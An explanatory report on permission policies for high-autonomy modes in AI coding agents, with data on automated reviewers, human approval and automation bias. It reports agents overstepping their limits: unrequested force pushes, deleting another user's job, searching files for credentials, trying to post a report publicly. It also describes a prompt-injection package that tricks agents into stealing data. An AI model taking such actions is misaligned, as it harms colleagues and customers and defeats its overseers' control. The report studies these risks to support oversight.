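# Who should be permitted to turn on high-autonomy AI modes

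## What high-autonomy modes are and who can turn them on now

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most agents offer several modes, which differ in how often a person must approve the agent's actions. In a high-autonomy mode, the agent takes many actions without approval for each one. It can then work for hours on a large task, but its mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them. An organization that uses agents therefore must decide who may turn such a mode on and what that person must show first.

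Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used programming agents, and both companies document the agents' modes in detail. People who do not program now have to choose between modes too. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has three modes, called Manual, Auto and Skip for short. OpenAI also offers the Codex modes to general ChatGPT users, as TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes.

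### From request to result

An agent works in a loop. Its operator, the person who starts and supervises it, types a request. A language model reads the request and proposes one action, such as opening a file or running a command. The agent's software checks the proposal against its rules and runs the action, refuses it or holds it. If the action runs, the output goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model reports a result.

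An approval prompt holds one action until a person allows or refuses it. Some modes replace the person with an automated reviewer, a second model that checks the action and blocks it if it looks risky. A bypass mode removes nearly all human and automated checks, so almost every proposed action runs immediately. The operator can still read the finished work in any mode, but that helps only with actions that someone can undo.

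A small task shows the differences. A developer asks an agent to correct a date error on an invoice page, run the tests and send the change to the repository, the shared store of the team's code. The agent reads the code, edits one file and runs the tests. It then tries to send the change (a "push"), but the server rejects it because a colleague has sent another change in the meantime. The agent now proposes a force push, which nobody asked for and which would overwrite the colleague's work.

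### How often an agent asks and what it can reach

People often confuse two settings that govern an agent's actions. The first determines when the agent must stop and ask, and the second determines what its actions can access or change. A sandbox enforces the second with a technical boundary on the files, networks and systems the agent can reach.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox mode determines whether the agent can only read files, can also write within the current project folder, or can use the whole computer. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. If the policy is never to ask, the operator sees no prompts in any sandbox mode. Under that policy, Codex cannot change any files in the read-only sandbox, but with no sandbox it can delete the developer's documents or send them over the internet.

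Anthropic makes the same separation in its documentation for Claude Code, and advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access. A permission that names only the mode is therefore incomplete, because an agent in bypass mode can do much more damage on a laptop that holds the password to the customer database than in a disposable container with a copy of the code.

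### The modes of Claude Code

Claude Code has six modes. In Manual mode, it reads the invoice code freely but prompts the developer for approval before the edit, the test run, the push and the force push. The last two prompts may differ by a single word in the command. When auto mode is available, prompts for shell commands can also include an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode.

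The acceptEdits mode lets the agent change files in the project folder and run common file commands, including deletion, without a prompt. The developer in the example would still see prompts for the tests and both pushes.

In plan mode, Claude explores the code and writes a plan, and normally doesn't change the code until the developer approves the plan. The developer then chooses whether Claude continues in auto mode or needs manual approval for each edit. People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

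In auto mode, edits inside the project folder go ahead, and an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls a classifier checks most other actions. Under the default rules, it allows an ordinary push to the repository in use and blocks a force push. Claude receives the reason for the block and can look for another route, such as merging a colleague's change first. The developer can clear the block, but only by naming the action and the branch (the line of work within the repository) that it would overwrite. A general "you can force-push" is not enough. The developer can also tighten the rules in conversation. For example, after "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return.

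The dontAsk mode is for unattended runs, such as automated test pipelines. It can be one of the strictest modes, even though it never prompts, because it refuses every action that would otherwise raise a prompt unless someone has approved that kind of action in advance. The invoice task would fail at the first edit if the developer had not already approved edits.

In bypassPermissions mode, the edit, the tests, the push and the force push all run immediately. Rules by which the user or company forbids an action still apply, and Claude Code still stops to ask before running a command that it recognizes as deleting, say, the user's whole home directory. Since version 2.1.311, users can turn off that prompt too.

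### The modes of Codex

Codex uses the sandbox as its permission boundary. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, lists three modes: Ask for approval, Auto-review and Full access.

In the Ask for approval mode, Codex reads, edits and tests the invoice code without a prompt, because those actions stay inside the project folder. The push needs the internet, so Codex stops and asks, and it asks again before the force push. This is the most cautious of the three modes, but it still runs many actions that Claude Code's Manual mode would stop for approval, so its name is a poor description of how much a person sees. OpenAI used to offer a policy called "untrusted", which prompted for every command that changed something, even if the sandbox already contained it. OpenAI retired that policy on 20 August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), though older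 documentation still lists it.

Auto-review keeps the same boundary but sends the two push requests to a reviewer agent instead of the developer. The reviewer checks for destructive actions, data leaks, attempts to find passwords and lasting damage to security. Low-risk and medium-risk requests can proceed. High-risk requests need enough authorization from the user, and the reviewer denies critical ones. It should approve the ordinary push, which the developer asked for, and deny the force push, which is destructive and which the developer never mentioned. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action does not run.

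In Full access there is no sandbox and there are no approvals, and both pushes go through.

The two automated reviewers examine different sets of actions. Claude Code's classifier examines shell commands even when they affect only the local machine. Codex's reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, so its value depends on where the operator has set the boundary between actions that need approval and those that don't. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns against broad advance approvals, such as one for every command that begins with "python", because they can remove that boundary.

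### Who controls each mode

The operator, the administrator of the company's account, and the vendor each have a say. Control of the four modes that replace or remove the person's approval is divided as follows.

| Mode | What an operator does to turn it on | Who else can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto | Nothing: new interactive sessions normally start in it | Company administrator; Anthropic, from its servers |
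| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Starts the session with a flag or saved setting, and accepts a warning once | Company administrator |
| Codex, Auto-review | Enables it in settings or starts with a flag | Company administrator |
| Codex, Full access | Enables it in settings or starts with a flag | Company administrator |

None of these steps tests what the operator knows. Access to Anthropic's auto mode depends on the subscription, the organization's settings, the cloud provider and the model. For bypass mode, a dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, and it does not normally appear again once the user accepts. *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar setting in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, that removes confirmation prompts in every project and shows a warning dialog the first time. In Codex, a single launch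 flag hands approvals to the automated reviewer. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports this flag as new in August 2026.

Anthropic has put more effort into stopping anyone other than the operator from turning on high-autonomy modes. Settings stored inside a project cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a stranger's code cannot raise the autonomy of the agent that opens it. In auto mode, the classifier also blocks Claude from launching another agent with approvals or the sandbox turned off, and from typing into its own interface to change its permissions.

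Companies can set stricter rules than the vendor's defaults, as OpenAI does for its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, as of May, staff worked with Auto-review on, and a central requirement that users could not override kept Codex inside the sandbox. Nobody covered by that requirement could turn on Full access, whatever their skill.

### How automated review became the default

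Pages from early 2026 describe the opposite of the present default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Claude Code asked before running commands or changing files unless the user chose otherwise, and auto mode was still a research preview. OpenAI released Auto-review in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access.

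On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, and on 14 August the change took effect for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Large companies and customers of outside cloud providers kept the old default for some weeks so administrators had time to review the change. According to Anthropic's changelog, sessions on outside providers began starting in auto mode on 25 September, and the next release extended this to every plan and provider. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described auto as the default on 28 September. In late October Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week on Pro, Max and Team plans.

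The November 2026 documentation lists some exceptions. Sessions start in Manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and so do automated runs with no permission mode set. Users who had chosen another default keep it. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* records that Anthropic renamed the asking mode from "default" to "Manual" in July, but settings files still use the old name. This can mislead anyone who checks a company's settings, because "default" in a file selects Manual mode, which is no longer the default.

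Anthropic's case for the change rests partly on a study with 1,053 paid testers and partly on how people used permission prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts, but that alone does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic concedes. The use of bypass mode supports the change better, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off as of June 2026. Without an automated reviewer, those sessions would realistically have had no reviewer.

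The company behind Cursor, another coding tool, reached a similar view. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, and the company has made automated review the default for new users. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at least once. OpenAI has not gone as far. Codex still asks at the sandbox boundary by default, and users of the ChatGPT desktop app must first enable the other two modes in its settings.

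In Codex, an organization that wants to require permission for automated review therefore has to decide who may use it. In Claude Code, an employee who has never changed a setting is probably already in a high-autonomy mode, so the organization has to turn the mode off before it can grant it to anyone.

### What role a mode leaves to the person

A mode also changes the person's job. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement, and they set out five levels by the role that remains for the user:

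- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the task.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or has reached a step that needs consent.
- An observer watches, and can stop the agent but not otherwise steer it.

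The five-role scheme uses "operator" more narrowly than usual. The word ordinarily means a person who starts and supervises an agent, and that person could hold any of the five roles. "Approver" can also mislead, because it suggests someone who clicks through every prompt, as in Manual mode, but the role belongs to the second-highest level of autonomy. Auto mode fits that role fairly well, since the developer hears from Claude mainly when the classifier has blocked something. In Bypass mode, the developer is close to an observer.

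Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. In Claude Code, for example, the same model can run in Manual mode in one session and in bypass mode in the next. Greater capability is therefore not in itself a reason to grant a freer mode. Someone still has to choose the mode and can be held responsible for that choice.

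They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, which gives it high autonomy but low agency. This distinction is close to the one between how often an agent asks a person and what it can access.

What a permission should require depends partly on the developer's role, because someone could be good at supervising an agent in Manual mode and poor at it in auto mode. In Manual mode, a developer has to recognize a dangerous command in the few seconds they give each prompt. In auto mode, the same developer has to state the task clearly, set the limits in advance, choose what the agent can reach, and judge finished work that nobody watched the agent do.

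### Qualification, seniority and sign-off

An organization that wants more than a warning dialog can require a qualification, seniority, or sign-off. A qualification is a tested or documented ability that a person must have before using the mode, shown, for example, by passing an exercise in which an agent proposes a harmful force push. Seniority is a minimum rank or length of experience, such as three years as an engineer. It is very easy to check, but it is only indirect evidence that the person can supervise an agent. Sign-off is approval by a second person or body, either before someone enables the mode or before a change takes effect. Claude Code's auto mode already has a form of sign-off on changes, because the classifier's default rules block Claude from merging a proposed change that no human has approved.

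An organization can combine these. It might let any qualified engineer use auto mode in a sandbox and ask for the security team's sign-off before anyone runs bypass mode on a machine with access to customer data.

The right requirement depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Checks on competence aim to prevent accidents, where the operator means well but the agent does damage that a more skilled person might have foreseen or caught. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. Checks on identity and purpose aim to prevent deliberate misuse by establishing who the operator is and what the agent is for. OpenAI checks identity by requiring its staff to sign in to Codex through the company's own workspace, which ties activity to an account but doesn't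 test the account holder's skill.

Neither kind of check can replace the other. A skilled attacker would easily pass a competence test, perhaps with a better score than most employees, and a well-meaning beginner with a verified passport can still let an agent erase a colleague's work. Seniority and sign-off partly cover both concerns, because a long record with an employer is some evidence of skill and good faith, and a second approver can ask about either. Whoever writes an access rule needs to decide whether it is meant to stop misuse or mistakes, since a rule aimed at one may do very little about the other.

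## Deciding which modes need permission

Before deciding who may turn on a mode, an organization has to decide which uses need permission. A use is a mode together with the files, accounts and networks that the agent can reach. Sorting uses is better than sorting modes alone, because the possible harm also depends on the agent's access.

### Sorting uses by their consequences

Four questions separate most of the uses that need permission from those that don't:

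- What could go wrong? An agent might delete files, expose a password, spend money or turn off a security check.
- Could someone undo it? A developer can restore an edited file from the project's history in seconds, but nobody can recall a password that has reached a public website.
- How far would the damage spread? It could stop at one folder or reach every customer.
- Who would bear the loss? It may be the operator, or it may be colleagues and customers who had no say.

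Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than the user wanted. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database that a live service depended on.

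Anthropic graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, based on how reversible an action is and how far its effects spread. A fully reversible action inside the local project scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale doesn't record who bears the loss. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses a separate label for actions that affect other people, money or the physical world. It also labels how sensitive the data is, because reading a bank record changes nothing but can still do harm.

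Software practitioners apply similar tests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. But 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, so "read-only" is too broad a category to exempt from permission.

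A list of dangerous commands has a similar weakness. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a routine command that clears out old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removed only files that the next build would recreate, but in another it removed the source code and its history. To address this, they run each command in a sandbox, show its effects to an automated reviewer and roll back whatever the reviewer rejects. They also block outgoing network access, because rollback can't retrieve data that has left the sandbox. Access rules are therefore safer when they are based on the environment a command runs in rather than on the command itself.

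For some common uses, the four questions give roughly these answers:

| Use | Worst likely result | Recovery | Who loses | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode in a disposable container with public code, no passwords and no network | A ruined container | Start a new one | The operator | None |
| Auto mode on a team's project | Colleagues' work lost or delayed | Usually possible from history or backups | The team | A general rule set by the team |
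| Bypass mode on a work laptop with saved logins | Leaked company data | Often impossible | The company and its customers | Individual permission, or a ban |
| Any mode that can change production systems | An outage or lost records | Slow, sometimes impossible | Customers | Individual permission, and a person checks each change |

The last column is a judgment, and a team with excellent backups could reasonably relax it.

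Some experienced users already set similar limits for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles three companies that Anthropic selected as satisfied customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and verifies each command when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

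### When only the operator can lose

The table's first row is based on who bears the risk. An operator who can lose only their own test machine can judge that risk for themselves, and requiring permission would protect nobody else. It would also send the approver many requests they have no reason to refuse, which would prepare them poorly for a request that needs careful review.

The argument is sound, but people can easily apply it to the wrong machine. Suppose a developer sets up a spare laptop, starts an agent in bypass mode and logs in to the company's code repository so that the agent can fetch a project. The laptop still belongs to the developer, but the login may let the agent delete colleagues' work. Passwords that the developer has forgotten are stored on the laptop can create the same risk. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings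 files for other credentials. Auto mode's rules block such a search, but in bypass mode no reviewer would check it.

Data raises the same problem. If the test machine holds a copy of the customer database, leaking that copy harms every customer in it, even though deleting it harms nobody.

An attacker could also exploit an agent's access to data and tools. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals all the data it can find. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The same attack would achieve very little on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

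An operator should therefore not need permission, even for bypass mode, if the machine has no credentials for shared systems, no data about other people, and no network access beyond what the task requires. Code that leaves the machine should still go through the team's usual review. Anyone who can't confirm these conditions is putting others at risk and should need permission. Many people won't be able to confirm them, because isolation takes work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability, and access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

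### Whether a refusal leaves careful review in place

Refusing auto mode seems cautious for uses that put others at risk, because a person must then approve each action. But this makes the work safer only if that person reads the approval prompts and recognizes when an action is dangerous.

Anthropic's largest test of this involved 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

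The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
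| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone blocks 937 commands (89.0%), and an average tester alone blocks 143. Together they would block 943 (89.6%), but the six blocks gained over the classifier alone would require someone to answer a prompt for every command, including the harmless ones.

The testers also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, where they were most needed. They caught 6 of these 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 at their overall rate. These commands seem to have been harder for people as well.

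People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main reason people missed dangerous commands, because they approved roughly five out of six even at the start.

### What the study leaves open about trained operators

These figures describe an average tester, and a trained operator might do much better. If such an operator caught half of the classifier's 116 misses, the two together would block 995 commands, or 94.5%. We can't tell from this study whether training can produce that result. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 143 who blocked it could be reliably careful people or a changing group who happened to be paying attention. The difference matters a great deal when choosing whom to permit, because we can select people for reliable care but not for happening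 to pay attention.

It is also unclear how many of the testers write software for a living. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but paid developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

The comparison itself has other limits. Anthropic commissioned the study on its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more closely. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees had wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated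 "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to a force push.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with the study, because someone checking one change they know is risky is likely to pay more attention than someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

An experiment by Yan supports that distinction. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance that nobody had requested. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two rates aren't directly comparable because Yan's experiment used milder actions and different participants, but its participants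 also saw few prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language.

In another group, an automated reviewer handled the routine actions and sent the others to the person, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, which limited the benefit of sending them to a person.

Carefulness in one task may not carry over to another either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or halt operations, approved six of the seven types of action without close review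 more often than other developers did. An organization therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully or work on safety-critical systems will also approve actions carefully.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

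Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so nobody can calculate the risk of an ordinary session in either mode without the flagging rates. If, hypothetically, the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and the ranking would reverse.

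Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose their own modes. If many of them, like the Gusto engineer, returned to manual approval for production work, the manual group contained more sessions where severe harm was possible. The comparison is good evidence that manual approval lets serious accidents through, but weak evidence that auto mode would have prevented them.

### Independent tests of automated reviewers

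Tests by outside researchers have produced much worse results for automated reviewers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cleaning up old files, in which the goal was clear but the exact targets or limits were not. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. This was partly because its classifier doesn't examine edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that overstepped.

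That test dates from April, but newer versions have the same weakness. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from the Qwen team. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the legitimate actions. Claude Code's reviewer was inconsistent too. When the researchers resubmitted its 24 actions, it approved 10 one time and 16 another.

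This is consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because the commands were dangerous in a different way. A reviewer could recognize Anthropic's planted commands from their text. In the maintenance requests, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. More capable reviewing models did not consistently help.

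Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, then resubmitted the same actions. Misses fell from 67% to 8% in Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% in Codex, and from 80% to 20% in Qwen Code. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

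The researchers took those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. An operator's own version would have gaps, and nobody has tested how much those gaps matter. Some errors remained even with an explicit rule. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized and approved 16 of them anyway, mostly because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

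This result is the best argument for having a knowledgeable operator. Someone who knows whose files are in the folder can give the reviewer that missing information once, before the work starts, instead of at every prompt. When deciding whether to permit auto mode on shared systems, it is therefore more useful to require a written statement of what the agent may change than a promise to supervise closely.

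Prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads, are a separate risk. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 of them, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models rather than the reviewer. Willison wants more independent confirmation before relying on it.

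### How a strict rule can lead to bypass mode

People who find prompts tiresome have several ways to avoid them. They can click through them. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March, and a later figure was 97%. They can also write an allow-rule, which approves a whole class of commands in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. It puts those that allow any shell command at 5%, and those that allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much, at another 43%. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

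Others turn to bypass mode, in which a quarter of interactive sessions started. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Some of the bypass sessions presumably ran in disposable containers, where bypass mode does little harm. Other evidence suggests that prompts drove people to bypass mode, though these figures don't prove it. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward skipping checks entirely. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, and 33.6% of their survey respondents said they had become less careful with requests over time.

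*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking permission, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often such settings cause damage, because they leave out the sessions that went well.

An organization that refuses auto mode may therefore end up with less review than before. In Claude Code, this can happen even if everyone follows the organization's policy. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules so that the classifier can check the commands they cover, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. If a developer once approved all Python commands and then loses access to auto mode, those commands will run in Manual mode without a prompt or a classifier check.

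A ban on auto mode needs to cover bypass mode and broad allow-rules as well, or it will mostly restrict people who don't try to get around it. It should also keep prompts few enough that someone might read them. Nuro's engineers disliked constant prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode was available, one engineer built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Many developers would accept an arrangement like that. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when its instructions were ambiguous.

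## How expertise affects supervision of automation in cockpits and clinics

Anthropic's study of paid testers did not establish whether a trained operator would catch more of an agent's mistakes than an average person. Aviation and medicine offer better evidence, because pilots and doctors have worked with automated systems for decades and researchers can compare beginners with veterans. In several experiments, experienced people caught more of a system's errors than beginners, but they still missed a large share. Their skill may also fade once the system does most of the work.

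### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system too rarely because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when it is wrong.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two errors people can make when supervising an automated system. An omission error is missing a problem that the system failed to report. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite contradictory information. An AI agent's operator would make an omission error by overlooking a force push that the automated reviewer let through, and a commission error by approving a force push because the agent described it as routine cleanup.

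In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

These conclusions are limited because experts could make the same kinds of error as beginners but far fewer of them, and the number of errors matters most to someone choosing an operator. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to act on when the automation fails silently.

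### Three meanings of expertise

Studies of automation use "expertise" for at least three things:

- Task skill is the ability to do the work without the system, such as reading a mammogram or landing an aircraft by hand.
- Failure knowledge is an understanding of when and how the system goes wrong, for example that a faulty sensor can set off a fire warning.
- Supervisory practice is experience of watching the system work, noticing its errors and correcting them.

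A person with one of these three kinds of expertise may lack the others. A radiologist with twenty years' experience has plenty of task skill but may never have used an AI tool. Most studies sort people by experience in their profession, which is a rough measure of task skill and a poor measure of the other two.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Mammography offers an unusually clear comparison between radiologists with different levels of experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were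 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Moderate experience helped very little.

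When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A clinic whose system is usually correct could therefore conclude from ordinary results alone that experience makes no difference. The difference appears only when the system fails, so an organization has to test how people handle failures to find it.

Diagnostic Imaging, a radiology publication, notes that the researchers did not test the same radiologists without AI for comparison. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to rate, so the wrong suggestions may have caused only part of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the comparison between experience groups strong but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. It was also wrong on 30% of the 40 test cases. Users of a more accurate tool would see fewer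 wrong suggestions, but they would also have less reason to doubt the ones they saw.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the radiologists' skill at the task. None of the radiologists could have known how this system fails or had practice supervising it, because it did not exist outside the experiment.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, suggests that stubbornness alone doesn't explain why the experienced radiologists did better. Stubborn radiologists would also reject good advice more often, which would make their resistance less valuable. In the study, medical students and primary care doctors made diagnoses with the help of an invented AI. The researchers calculated a ratio for automation bias, which is above 1 when the AI misleads people toward wrong diagnoses. It was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five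 years of experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years and 0.9 for those with eleven or more.

A separate ratio is above 1 when people keep their own wrong diagnosis even though the AI has offered the right one. It also fell with experience, from 1.1 among students to 0.68 in the most experienced group. The most experienced people were therefore better at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, as one would expect if they could judge the advice on its merits.

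Experts can apply that judgment only to what they have looked at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram showed no cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Task skill therefore offers limited protection against this kind of omission error.

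### Who gains from AI assistance

An organization might want to predict who will resist wrong advice from an AI, and also who does better work with AI than without it overall, including when the AI is right.

An experiment published in 2024 had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of the AI also varied, from increasing a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points.

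Experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. The researchers compared radiologists with more and less than about six years of experience, chest specialists with other radiologists, and those who had used AI tools with those who hadn't. They found no significant difference in overall benefit for these factors, alone or combined. Years of experience and specialization measure task skill. Previous use of AI tools is closer to a measure of supervisory practice, but a crude one, because someone can use a tool for years without learning to catch its mistakes.

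The quality of the AI's own prediction mattered more. Radiologists gained more on cases where the prediction was closer to the truth.

The researchers also tested whether weaker radiologists gained more from AI. When they used the same X-rays to measure both skill and benefit, each additional point of unassisted error seemed to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate X-rays. A radiologist who misjudges an X-ray by bad luck would probably do better on a second reading even without AI, so if the second reading is done with AI, that improvement would be wrongly attributed to it. An organization could make the same mistake if it tests employees on a set of tasks and then has them repeat those tasks with AI.

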